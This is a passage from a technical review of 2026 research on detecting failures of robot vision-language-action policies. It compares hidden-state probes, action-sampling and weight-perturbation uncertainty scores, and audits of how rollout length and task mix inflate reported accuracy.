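| Simulation, four tasks | 77, 88 | 0.988 (0.973 to 0.999) | 0.991 (0.980 to 1.000) |
| Real robot, pot and lid | 11, 8 | 0.74 (0.45 to 0.93) | 0.70 (0.44 to 0.95) |
| Real robot, stacking cups | 14, 8 | 0.61 (0.32 to 0.85) | 0.60 (0.33 to 0.86) |

All the real-robot intervals include 0.5, so these monitors may be no better than guessing. Other variants reached 0.84 on the pot task and 0.70 on the cup task, but Ahmed and colleagues chose the best of several variants for each task after seeing the results. They attribute the weak results to short recordings, since an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

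In some attempts where the robot never grasped the lid, the features labeled as holding the lid still became active briefly. A probe trained on hidden states may therefore miss a failed grasp if the policy's internal state wrongly represents it as successful.

### Both inputs in one model

In *VLA-Scope* (September 2026), Zhu, Liu and Liu trained one model on both inputs. They ran OpenVLA on ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks with seven types of change: background, camera, instruction, lighting, image noise, object layout and the robot's starting position. The runs produced 751 successes and 649 failures. They held out one task at a time for testing.

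The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w · x))).

The 53 numbers in x come from three sources:

- Seven indicate the type of change, which a separate classifier predicts from the first image and the instruction with 91% accuracy.
- Fourteen summarize the actions so far, with the average size and step-to-step change along each of six axes, the average gripper command, and how often the gripper command switches.
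- Thirty-two summarize the hidden states, averaged from step 10 to the current step and compressed with PCA.

Zhu and colleagues compared detectors after 30 and 60 actions. All 1,400 rollouts were still running at both points, so elapsed time was the same for successes and failures.

| Detector | After 30 actions | After 60 actions |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Scope | 0.768 | 0.850 |
| ActProbe | 0.760 | 0.813 |
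| SAFE-MLP | 0.729 | 0.806 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.687 | 0.741 |

This is also the fairest comparison of ActProbe and SAFE-MLP, since neither method's developers ran it and the team chose settings for both using a validation task. ActProbe leads by 0.03 after 30 actions and by less than 0.01 after 60. At least for OpenVLA on these tasks, separate probes trained on actions and on hidden states perform about equally well.

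The ablation shows what each input adds to the joint model after 60 actions.

| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Type of change | 0.674 |
| Actions | 0.776 |
| Actions and type | 0.791 |
| Hidden states and type | 0.834 |
| All three | 0.850 |

Adding hidden states to the other two inputs raises the AUROC by 0.059, while adding actions raises it by 0.015. Actions are therefore partly redundant once the model has hidden states. Adding them still reduced false alarms from 16.6% to 12.5%, though the share of failures caught fell from 72.1% to 70.7%. The ablation did not test hidden states alone or with only actions. Since a classifier can identify the type of change from the policy's initial features, the hidden states may already contain most of that information.

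Predicting failure from the type of change scores 0.674 without any information about how the rollout is going. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% for altered layouts to 77.5% for altered cameras, so recognizing the type helps predict the outcome. This is useful to an operator, but it requires training examples of each type, and a new type wouldn't fit any of the seven categories.

The step-to-step changes in hand movement mattered most among the action features. Removing them from the model with actions and type lowered its AUROC from 0.791 to 0.706, while removing the gripper features made no real difference. An instruction embedding helped ActProbe a lot on GR00T, but here, adding one to the action features in a logistic model lowered the AUROC on held-out tasks from 0.775 to 0.657. The model had only nine tasks to learn from and probably overfitted to their wording.

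The false-alarm rate of 12.5% applies only to a single decision after 60 actions. If an alarm at any earlier step also counts, VLA-Scope catches 84% of failures but flags 51% of successes. The complete system scores only rollouts that its first stage identifies as altered. That stage missed 216 of the 1,400 altered rollouts, including 45 that failed.

Other tests of combined inputs give mixed results. *Tri-Info* (2026) predicts failures from statistical measures of actions and of encoded camera images and robot states. The entropy of actions and the dependence between successive actions together gave an AUROC of 0.898, and adding a measure that links states to actions raised it only to 0.900. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the network and training the same. Camera images combined with the history of states and actions worked best, followed by images alone, then states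 and actions alone. Neither study used the policy's own hidden states as the second input, so VLA-Scope provides more direct evidence that hidden states and actions complement each other.

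## Disagreement between model variants as an action score, 2026

The action-based scores described so far use the outputs of one fixed policy. In 2026, several groups instead compared the actions of slightly different versions of a policy. The versions should agree in familiar scenes and diverge in scenes the training data covers poorly.

### Two sources of spread

A policy's actions can vary for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that the policy has learned from varied demonstrations. If some people passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the policy will do both. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the policy's own weights. Many sets of weights fit the demonstrations about equally well, and in an unfamiliar scene they may produce different actions. For an action a and weights θ, the total variance is

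Var(a) = E_θ[Var(a | θ)] + Var_θ(E[a | θ]).

The first term is the average spread within one version of the policy, and the second is the spread between the versions' average actions. Suppose −1 means passing on the left, +1 means passing on the right, and two versions fit the demonstrations equally well.

| Scene | Version A | Version B | Spread within a version | Spread between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
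| Familiar obstacle | Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 1 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar obstacle | Always left | Always right | 0 | 1 |

Sampling many actions from version A alone gives a high score in the first scene, where both plans work, and zero in the second, where the demonstrations don't determine which way to go.

The two sources are harder to separate in real policies. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) plots repeated samples from π0.5. When the gripper was about to touch a mug and could close now or later, the samples formed separate clusters. In unfamiliar conditions, they scattered widely. The spread of one policy's samples can therefore increase in unfamiliar scenes too, but a high score may just mean that the policy could act in more than one way.

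### Random changes to the weights

Lee and Har create the versions by adding random noise to a trained VLA's weights. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), works as follows:

1. Choose one weight matrix W₀ in every transformer layer except the first. In π0.5, these matrices belong to the vision-language part, which processes the scene before the policy generates actions.
2. For each variant, draw two thin random matrices A and B with 64 columns each, and replace W₀ with W₀ + (σ/√d) A Bᵀ, where d is the number of inputs to the matrix and σ sets the strength of the change.
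3. Keep these changes fixed for the whole rollout.
4. At each planning step, run the original policy and four variants from the same starting noise. The robot executes only the original's actions.
5. Compute the variance across the five versions for each number in the action chunk, and average these variances.

The change is "low-rank" because A Bᵀ has a rank of at most 64. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, A and B contain about 262,000 random numbers, whereas changing every weight independently would require 4.2 million.

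Reusing the noise is meant to remove the first source of spread. If all five versions have learned the same split between left and right, they should usually go the same way when given the same noise. But when the noise is close to the boundary between the two, a small change in the weights can flip the plan, so PFD can still rise in a familiar scene with two good plans.

The variants are also only a rough substitute for uncertainty about the weights, since they aren't checked to fit the demonstrations as well as the original does. Results depend heavily on σ, which Lee and Har tuned on labelled successes and failures, so PFD needs some failures even though it needs no training. The best σ was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that outputs continuous action chunks without sampling.

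### Results by type of shift

Lee and Har ran π0.5 500 times on each of 12 LIBERO-PRO suites. They fitted PCA-kmeans and RND to 50 ordinary successes per suite. ACE and plain sampling used the same five action chunks. They scored plain sampling with the same variance formula as PFD. The table gives the average AUROC over four suites for each type of change.

| Score | Position | Surroundings | Object appearance | All 12 suites |
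|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFD | 0.836 | 0.843 | 0.919 | 0.866 |
| ACE | 0.765 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.843 |
| Plain sampling | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.883 | 0.814 |
| RND | 0.723 | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.736 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.596 | 0.689 | 0.589 | 0.625 |

PFD has the highest average and beats plain sampling on every suite. Its lead over ACE is less secure, because each scores higher on six suites. Most of the difference comes from one suite with moved objects, where PFD scored 0.640 and ACE 0.428. Without that suite, their averages are 0.886 and 0.880. ACE used five samples per step here, compared with 30 to 256 in FIPER.

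PFD leads more clearly in balanced accuracy, at 0.760 compared with 0.712 for plain sampling and 0.706 for ACE. Its result for changed appearance is based partly on very few policy failures, about 11 on one of those suites and 32 on another.

The embedding-based scores were inconsistent. PCA-kmeans reached 0.948 on one suite with changed surroundings but only 0.362 on the long tasks with changed objects. RND ranged from 0.542 to 0.968.

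PFD detected a failure of the kind that action-based scores are supposed to miss. The robot picked up a bowl and placed it where the plate had been during training, although the plate had moved. PFD's score crossed the threshold before the robot failed. Plain sampling also did well on that suite, with an AUROC of 0.943 compared with PFD's 0.961, so a policy's samples can vary even when the robot's movement looks confident.

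### A black cup instead of a green one

Lee and Har trained π0.5 on a real arm to put a green cup in a box and then tested it with a black cup. The policy succeeded 30 times and failed 20 times.

| Score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.948 | 0.908 |
| PFD | 0.862 | 0.825 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.822 | 0.733 |
| Plain sampling | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| ACE | 0.716 | 0.725 |

PFD came second to RND, an embedding-based score. Every test rollout used the black cup, so RND couldn't have separated failures from successes by the new color and must have detected something that happened during the failed attempts. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure are more closely linked when the robot has only one task.

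PFD's lead over plain sampling in balanced accuracy is equivalent to catching one more of the 20 failures. The strength setting from simulation, σ = 0.6, also didn't carry over. The best σ in a separate set of green-cup rollouts was 0.1, and at 0.3 the AUROC had fallen to 0.40.

### Two trained policies

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compared separately trained policies instead. For VLAs, the team fine-tuned two copies of the same base model on the same data, each in a different random order. Römer also led the FIPER study.

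At each stage s, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action chunk, a flow-matching policy computes a velocity, the direction in which to move the partly formed chunk x. The team's score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), compares the velocities v₁ and v₂ that the two policies compute at the same point:

VFD = average over noise of Σ [s / (1 − s)] × ‖v₁(x, s) − v₂(x, s)‖² × Δs,

where Δs is the step size. A disagreement at s = 0.9 counts nine times as much as one of the same size at s = 0.5. With these weights and ideal velocity fields, the continuous version of the sum equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies' action distributions.

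If both policies have learned the same even split between left and right, their velocities match and VFD is zero. VFD can also detect disagreements that leave the average action unchanged. For example, if one policy always goes straight into the obstacle and the other splits evenly between left and right, both have an average action of zero, but their velocities differ.

Römer and colleagues tested failure detection with a small policy on PushT and with SmolVLA on LIBERO-Plus and a real Franka arm. The LIBERO-Plus test used 1,800 rollouts under six types of change. The Franka arm placed a bowl on a plate, stacked bowls and put a Lego brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects in the background. All thresholds came from successful rollouts. The table gives balanced accuracy.

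| Score | PushT | LIBERO-Plus | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| logpZO | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| RND-OE | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| ACE | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| STAC | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

On LIBERO-Plus, VFD was best for five types of change, while ACE led by 0.01 when the camera moved. logpZO and RND-OE caught 99% of failures but flagged almost two-thirds of successes. VFD caught 92% of failures and flagged 34% of successes, which is still a lot of interruptions.

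On the real robot, the choice between VFD and logpZO depends on how much early alarms matter. VFD caught 60% of failures and flagged 13% of successes, while logpZO caught 90% of failures but flagged 51% of successes. logpZO's alarms came much earlier, so its TWA was higher (0.64 compared with 0.58). On the drawer task, VFD caught only 30% of failures and did worse than both embedding-based scores.

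The comparison may understate ACE, because every method used a constant threshold. In FIPER, ACE worked best with one that changed over time.

### Uncertainty heads on identical policies

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the second policy is necessary. Its "heads" are embedding-based scores that measure how far an observation's embedding is from those of the training demonstrations. They need neither labelled failures nor further training of the policy.

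For a new embedding z and stored embeddings Z, the score is the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data:

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) [k(Z, Z) + λI]⁻¹ k(Z, z).

Here k is a similarity that falls from 1 to 0 as distance grows, and λ is a small constant. With one stored embedding and λ close to zero, the score reduces to u = 1 − k². An identical observation scores 0, one with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.75, and a very different one scores almost 1.

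One head, KV-CTX, uses the vision-language features and the robot's state. The other, KV-DEC, uses the last hidden state of the part that generates actions.

To compare the scores fairly, Keller and colleagues computed all of them for the same SmolVLA policies and LIBERO-10 starting scenes. They used only the first observation, so the comparison tests whether a score can predict failure before the robot moves. The first results column below gives the rank correlation between each score and failure rate across tasks. The other two give the AUROC for predicting failures within a task, one in ordinary scenes and the other in a separate experiment with altered inputs.

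| Score | Ranking tasks | Within tasks, ordinary scenes | Within tasks, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV-DEC | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| KV-CTX | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| VFD | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| ACE | 0.43 | About 0.5 or below | Not tested |
| Token entropy | −0.09 | About 0.5 or below | Not tested |

SmolVLA has no action tokens, so token entropy here measures how well the vision-language model predicts its own input. The poor result for token entropy is therefore weak evidence about the action-token entropy in *SAFE*.

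The first column overstates how good the scores are. Some tasks had no demonstrations at first, and a score could do well just by separating those tasks from the rest. Counting the training demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82, higher than any of the scores. ACE also partly tracked the number of demonstrations. Its correlation with that number was 0.64 at first and fell to 0.21 once every task had some, while VFD's was still 0.82.

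Within tasks, all the scores were weak in ordinary scenes. About 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated runs from the same starting scene, which no score based on the first observation could predict. With altered inputs, KV-DEC led VFD by 0.03 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.05).

### Recognizing a change without predicting harm

Keller and colleagues separately tested whether the scores could distinguish altered starting observations from ordinary ones, regardless of whether the policy would fail. These are some of the 17 changes, with the AUROC for detecting each one.

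| Change | KV-DEC | KV-CTX | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typo in the instruction | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Target moved by 10 cm | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Noise in both camera images | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Reported hand position wrong by 3 cm | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

When changes began partway through a rollout, KV-CTX averaged 0.80, KV-DEC 0.79, and VFD 0.76. The study didn't test ACE or token entropy on either version of this task.

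Changes that were easier to detect generally reduced success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79, but there were large exceptions. Among the changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others made the policy fail every time. Some scene changes that it detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points. A separate head for the wrist camera detected image noise with an AUROC of 0.82, though the noise did not measurably reduce success.

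These experiments don't show whether the heads would give useful alarms during a task, because Keller and colleagues measured responses to changes made at a known time rather than warnings before a failure. They also didn't compare the heads with simpler distance measures, such as Mahalanobis distance, so the heads' performance may not come from the Gaussian process.

### Does disagreement beat sampling?

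Across these studies, comparing versions of a policy generally works better than measuring the spread of one policy's actions, but the size of the gain varies. Only Lee and Har compare the two using the same variance formula. On LIBERO-PRO, PFD with the original and one variant averaged 0.852, compared with 0.814 for plain sampling with five action chunks. The gain on their real robot was too small to be strong evidence.

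The other studies have no plain sampling baseline for failure detection, so ACE is the closest substitute. VFD beat ACE on all three test beds used by Römer and colleagues and in the tests by Keller and colleagues. PFD's small AUROC lead over ACE shows that some of the apparent gain over sampling depends on how a detector summarizes the samples. No study has compared PFD with VFD on the same rollouts.

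Keller and colleagues also tested a score that measures the distance between actions sampled independently from two policies. It had a correlation of 0.56 with task failure, compared with 0.75 for VFD using the same policies. In the two-plan scene, half of all action pairs would fall on opposite sides of the obstacle even if the policies were identical, so this score still mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, despite using a second policy.

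### Extra passes or extra policies

The methods differ more clearly in computation time. Römer and colleagues timed VFD on SmolVLA, which takes 170 milliseconds to produce an action chunk on their hardware.

| Method | Preparation | Extra work at each planning step |
|---|---|---|
| PFD | Tune σ on labelled rollouts | One to four more runs of the policy |
| VFD, second policy | Train another policy | 32 to 89 ms |
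| VFD, perturbed copy | Tune the noise strength | 29 ms |
| KV-CTX | Process the demonstrations once | A distance calculation on existing features |
| KV-DEC | Process the demonstrations once | Nine more steps of the action generator |

Using a perturbed copy avoids training a second policy but saves almost no computing time while the robot runs. On the real robot, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a second trained policy at the same reduced setting and 0.73 for the standard version of VFD. ACE reached 0.54 and logpZO 0.70. Perturbing only the action generator takes less computation, but accuracy reached at most 0.62, which supports Lee and Har's decision to perturb the vision-language part. Using four trained policies raised accuracy to 0.78 but added 251 milliseconds per step.

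Another option is to estimate uncertainty only for the last layer's weights. Römer and colleagues found that this ranked tasks much worse than using a second policy did. It also took about five hours to fit per checkpoint, compared with 30 minutes to fine-tune the second policy.

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrects an error in BayesDiff, an earlier last-layer method. BayesDiff treats the weights as if they were redrawn at every step from noise to action. Suppose an error in the weights shifts the action by e/T at each of T steps. If the error stays the same, the shifts add up to e. If each step draws a new error, the shifts mostly cancel, and the variance of their sum is T times smaller. In a toy problem with 100 steps, BayesDiff estimated only 1/46 of the correct variance, while the corrected method came within 1%. On three robot benchmarks, the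 corrected method matched or beat several other estimators that need only one trained policy.

The option that takes the least compute is to measure how much the path from noise to action bends. Rao and colleagues do this with velocities that the policy already computes. If the policy puts all its probability on one action, the path is straight and its speed is constant. They report that in several settings this score matches or beats detectors that need more compute. But the path also bends when the policy could follow either of two good plans, so a high score is ambiguous, as it is with sampling.

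## Audits of rollout length and task mix, autumn 2026

In most simulated tests, a rollout ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one runs to the step limit. A detector therefore has more steps in which to raise an alarm during failed rollouts, and any score that grows with time ends up higher in them. Three studies from October and November 2026 measured how much accuracy this difference alone can produce. Each used a clock baseline, a score that depends only on the number of steps elapsed.

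The problem was already known, and *SAFE* cut its rollouts to equal length in 2025 to avoid it. The new studies tested how much the problem affects published results. The broadest of them, *EgoOddball*, also examined a second shortcut, recognizing which tasks are hard.

### A clock on the eight rollouts

In the eight-rollout example from the first section, the four successes end after 10, 12, 15 and 20 steps, and the four failures run for all 41 steps, numbered 0 to 40. A clock set to step 20 goes off halfway through every failure and never during a success, because the longest success ends with step 19. Its balanced accuracy is 1.0 and its TWA is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, both higher than the original detector's.

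TWA offers some protection when successes can take nearly as long as failures. Suppose the slowest success takes 36 steps instead of 20.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | TWA |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Clock at step 20, slowest success 20 steps | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Clock at step 36, slowest success 36 steps | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Clock at step 15, slowest success 36 steps | 0.88 | 0.69 |

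The clock at step 36 still classifies every rollout correctly, but its alarms come so late that they add almost nothing to its TWA. Moving it to step 15 recovers much of the lost TWA but adds one false alarm.

### The most that length alone can achieve

Li and colleagues derive a ceiling on what any clock can score. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful rollouts that last at most τ steps, and F_F(τ) the same share for failures. A detector that depends only on the step number must alarm at some fixed step τ, or never. It then flags exactly the rollouts that last longer than τ steps. It catches 1 − F_F(τ) of the failures and leaves F_S(τ) of the successes unflagged, so

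balanced accuracy = ½ [1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)].

The ceiling is the value at the step where the gap between F_S and F_F is largest. In the example, all successes and no failures have ended after 20 steps, so the gap is 1 and so is the ceiling. The same argument gives a ceiling for TWA, the largest value over τ of

½ [(1 − τ/(T − 1)) (1 − F_F(τ)) + F_S(τ)],

where T is the maximum length.

Computing the balanced-accuracy ceiling requires only the lengths and outcomes of the test rollouts. The ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 released sets of rollouts from FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE. In the other four, most successful rollouts also ran to the maximum length.

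A high ceiling doesn't show that a particular detector exploits length. An operator also couldn't use the ceiling in deployment, because finding the best step requires knowing the lengths of the test rollouts.

### FIPER against a calibrated clock

For a fairer baseline, Li and colleagues added the elapsed step count as another score in FIPER's released code. It used the same windows, calibration rollouts, thresholds and choice of settings as the real detectors. The table gives balanced accuracy, then TWA.

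| Task | FIPER | Calibrated clock | Length-only ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 / 0.542 | 0.726 / 0.511 | 0.759 / 0.520 |
| Stacking | 0.732 / 0.617 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.992 / 0.646 |
| PushT | 0.712 / 0.554 | 0.971 / 0.525 | 0.995 / 0.570 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 / 0.676 | 0.850 / 0.498 | 0.900 / 0.522 |
| PushChair | 0.969 / 0.836 | 1.000 / 0.833 | 1.000 / 0.833 |

The clock has clearly higher balanced accuracy than FIPER on Sorting and PushT, and it matches or slightly beats FIPER on the two real tasks. It loses on Stacking only because its calibrated threshold is so late that it never alarms. A simpler clock, set to the 95th percentile of the lengths of successful calibration rollouts, alarms at step 91 on Stacking, catching 99% of failures and flagging 3.5% of successes. This simpler clock would match or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on all five tasks, although FIPER's figures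 are averaged over ten target false-alarm rates and the simpler clock uses only one.

The calibrated clock does worse against FIPER on TWA, where it is never significantly ahead and is clearly behind on Stacking and Pretzel. But the clock's ceiling is higher than FIPER's TWA on Stacking and PushT, so a better-placed clock could still score higher than FIPER on those two tasks.

The PushChair results weaken the case for requiring both signals. FIPER's lead over ACE in average TWA came entirely from this task, where FIPER did improve on its components. But every PushChair failure lasted longer than every success, and a score based only on elapsed time achieves the same TWA as FIPER.

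Only 21% of FIPER's detections on PushT and 3% on Stacking came after the step by which 95% of calibration successes had finished, so FIPER is not simply flagging rollouts that run long. It catches 98% of PushT failures, nearly as many as the clock, but performs worse because it leaves only 44% of successes unflagged, compared with the clock's 94%. On PushChair, 70% of detections came after that step, but this figure is based on ten failures.

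### Comparing rollouts that are still running

One way to remove the advantage of a clock, meaning a score based only on elapsed time, is to compare only rollouts that are still running at the same step. Li and colleagues choose a step, such as a quarter of the length of the longest rollout, drop the rollouts that have already ended, and count only alarms raised before that step. A clock raises an alarm on either all of the remaining rollouts or none of them, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5.

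At the quarter mark, FIPER scores 0.547 on Sorting and 0.601 on Stacking, both modestly above guessing. On PushT it scores 0.533, with an interval that includes 0.5. The quarter mark is a demanding test because a robot that makes its first mistake halfway through still counts as a missed failure.

Over whole rollouts, the embedding-based score RND-OE trailed FIPER, the combined score, by 0.07 on Sorting and 0.03 on Stacking. At the quarter mark, RND-OE was slightly ahead on both tasks, scoring 0.575 and 0.650. FIPER requires a second signal, which makes early alarms rarer and may explain part of the change.

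On Sorting, the ranking nearly reverses at the quarter mark. The audit compared six scores (the clock and five detectors), and in 14 of the 15 pairs, the score with the higher balanced accuracy over whole rollouts had the lower balanced accuracy at the quarter mark. The rank correlation is −0.87, where −1 would be a complete reversal, but its 95% interval runs from −1.00 to −0.07. Five of the 14 reversals involve the clock, which drops from first place to last. Without the clock, the correlation is −0.80 and the interval extends to +0.20, so the audit doesn't establish a reversal among the five detectors.

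Only three of the 400 Sorting rollouts had ended by the quarter mark, and the reversal remains when both rankings use only the other 397. The reversal therefore comes from which alarms are counted rather than from which rollouts remain. On Stacking, the two rankings agree somewhat, with a correlation of +0.33.

The older remedy, used in *SAFE*, of measuring accuracy over the length of the shortest rollout may work just as well for choosing a detector. Li and colleagues used half of the Sorting rollouts to select detectors by this measure and, separately, by accuracy at the quarter mark. The two measures led to the same choices.

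### STAC's running sum

Sentinel's rule sums each score from the start of the rollout. Under this rule, a score based only on elapsed time had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 to 1.0 on the ten PushT settings, and no variant of STAC was clearly better in any of them. At the quarter mark, STAC's balanced accuracy fell to between 0.49 and 0.63.

Most of STAC's accuracy on PushT appears only later in the rollout, when it is hard to separate from the effect of elapsed time. The embedding distances use the same running sum as STAC, and their accuracy over whole rollouts was also close to that of elapsed time alone. The PushT results give little reason to prefer either embedding-based or action-based scores.

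On the real PushChair task, successes ended between steps 12 and 24 and failures between steps 40 and 84. The clock raised its alarm at step 24. It caught all ten failures but also flagged two of the ten successes, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 0.90. STAC's variants scored 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-4o, the best video monitor, scored 0.95. It missed one failure and raised no false alarms.

An exploratory test on the same PushChair videos suggests that early images contain some signal of failure. Li and colleagues extracted features from each frame with a general image network and measured their distance from the features of successful runs. They used only the steps before any rollout had ended, so rollout length could not help distinguish failures from successes. The distance separated the two with an AUROC of 0.94 (95% interval 0.79 to 1.00). When they covered a quarter of each test image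 with a black square, a change unrelated to the outcome, the distance rose but the AUROC fell to 0.33.

### Changing only the stopping rule

To isolate the cause, Li and colleagues ran a fixed GR00T policy on four SimplerEnv tasks for 816 new rollouts, all of which continued to the step limit. The clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.500 on the full-length rollouts. Ending the same rollouts at the moment of success raised it to 0.965 (interval 0.946 to 0.981). They had specified this test in advance, unlike most of the analyses of released data. The result was nearly inevitable, though, because every failure ran to the limit and the clock's threshold came from the lengths of successes. The experiment does show that successes on these tasks end well before the limit.

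In the same rollouts, a simplified image-distance score still partly separated failures from successes after the effect of length was removed. Its AUROC was 0.905 when successes stopped early, below the clock's 1.000. Among rollouts still running at the quarter, half and three-quarter marks, its AUROC was 0.73, 0.76 and 0.68.

Image distance adds little to a model that already uses the robot's state and actions. In one test, three models predicted failure a quarter of the way through 416 new rollouts. The model that used only the task and elapsed time had an AUROC of 0.500. Adding the robot's position, joint angles and recent actions raised it to 0.715, and adding image distance as well raised it to 0.726. This test did not count under the rules set beforehand because one task had too few successes left. In a second test, with 1,248 rollouts of two tasks, the gain from image distance was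 0.0035 (0.0007 to 0.0062), well below the 0.02 that the team had defined as useful.

This score is a weak version of an embedding-based score, because it reduces a general network's features to one distance. VLA-Scope gained 0.059 from the policy's own hidden states at a fixed step, but its action features did not include the robot's joint angles or position. Both results could be right if the policy's hidden states contain information beyond image novelty, or if they partly substitute for the missing joint angles and position.

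### Settings chosen on the test rollouts

Li and colleagues estimated how much choosing FIPER's settings on the test rollouts had improved its results. They split those rollouts in two, chose the settings on one half, measured the result on the other, and then swapped the halves.

FIPER's average TWA fell by 0.040, mostly because of a drop of 0.153 on Pretzel, which has only 20 test rollouts. Balanced accuracy barely changed. The drop in average TWA is twice FIPER's published lead over ACE. ACE's settings also came from the test rollouts, so its score might fall too, and it remains unclear which of the two scores higher.

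### Credit for recognizing hard tasks

Even when rollouts are cut to equal length within each task, a score can get a high AUROC on pooled tasks just by identifying the task, if failure rates differ between tasks. Suppose a robot fails 90% of the time on task A and 10% of the time on task B, with equally many rollouts of each. Scoring every rollout of A as 1 and every rollout of B as 0 can't distinguish failures from successes within either task, but it gives a pooled AUROC of 0.90 because most failures come from A and most successes from B.

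In the π0-FAST rollouts from *SAFE*, cutting each task's rollouts to the length of its shortest one reduces the clock's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.587. Excluding one task lowers it further, to 0.45. All 50 of that task's rollouts fail and run to the limit, so they remain longer than the other tasks' rollouts after the cut.

Predicting failure only from each task's failure rate, estimated on other rollouts, gives a pooled AUROC of 0.843. The *SAFE* probes averaged 0.81 to 0.82 on seen tasks across their four simulated settings. A probe could therefore get a high pooled AUROC on seen tasks largely by recognizing the task. An unseen task has no known failure rate, so this reference can't be computed for it, but a probe may still raise its AUROC by recognizing scenes that look difficult.

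The audit also supports the decision to cut rollouts. The fixed score based on the least likely action token had an AUROC of 0.88 over whole rollouts and 0.63 after the cut. The AUROC of maximum token entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.54. These drops add to the doubts about the windowed entropy results of Tang and colleagues, who scored whole LIBERO rollouts of a different policy.

Neither rollout length nor task mix can explain the real Franka results in *SAFE*. The Franka rollouts had equal lengths within each task, and each task contributed as many successes as failures, so a score that was constant within each task would get exactly 0.5. The WidowX rollouts all last 50 steps, which rules out length, but their failure rates could still differ by task.

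### The first five plans

Two other studies found the same length effect with different policies. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial for *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, a study of how reworded instructions affect VLAs. Successes took a median of 13 planning steps and failures 28. Separating failures from successes by the number of planning steps gave an AUROC of 1.000.

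They then compared four action-based scores over whole rollouts and over the first five planning steps, which every rollout reached. Three measure how much the policy's actions change when the instruction, the image or the hidden activations change slightly, and the fourth compares the last executed actions with the new plan.

| What changes or is compared | Whole rollout | First five plans | First five plans, extra object in scene |
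|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction wording | 0.836 | 0.480 | 0.600 |
| Image | 0.959 | 0.444 | 0.512 |
| Hidden activations | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.509 |
| Successive actions | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.524 |

The second column is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 14 of the 500 rollouts failed and every interval includes 0.5. Li, Tan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of statistical power and don't take it as evidence that the scores don't work. The last column comes from 500 rollouts with a distracting mug in the scene, 51 of which failed. Only the score based on rewording the instruction gave an early signal in those rollouts, and it was small.

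The other scores improved later, with those based on hidden activations and successive actions reaching 0.70 to 0.79 among rollouts still running at about the twelfth planning step. Action-based scores thus contain information beyond elapsed time, but on this policy it appears after most successful rollouts have finished. The remaining successes are unusually slow, so the late figures may not apply to typical rollouts. The study included no embedding-based detector.

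### Early cuts and the cost of an alarm

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Plus. All 262 failures ran to the 220-step limit, and counting action chunks again gave an AUROC of 1.000. One of their monitors measures the time since the robot's hand last moved by more than a centimetre. Cutting rollouts to equal length within each task, as *SAFE* does, reduced that monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637.

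They also counted how many test sets each monitor passed. A monitor passed a test set if its interval lay clearly on the good side of a reference value. AUCPDT is the metric from VLA-FAIL that rewards early alarms.

| Monitor | Input | AUROC, whole rollout | AUROC, early cut | AUCPDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps since progress | Hand position | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Action jerk | Actions | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
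| Spread of sampled actions | Actions | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| *SAFE*-style probes | Hidden states | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Clock | None | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The probes on hidden states still detect failures after the early cut, while action jerk does no better than the clock. This is limited evidence for embeddings over actions, because the probes were trained on labelled failures and jerk is a fixed formula. The clock's results in the last column show that AUCPDT doesn't remove the effect of rollout length when successes stop early.

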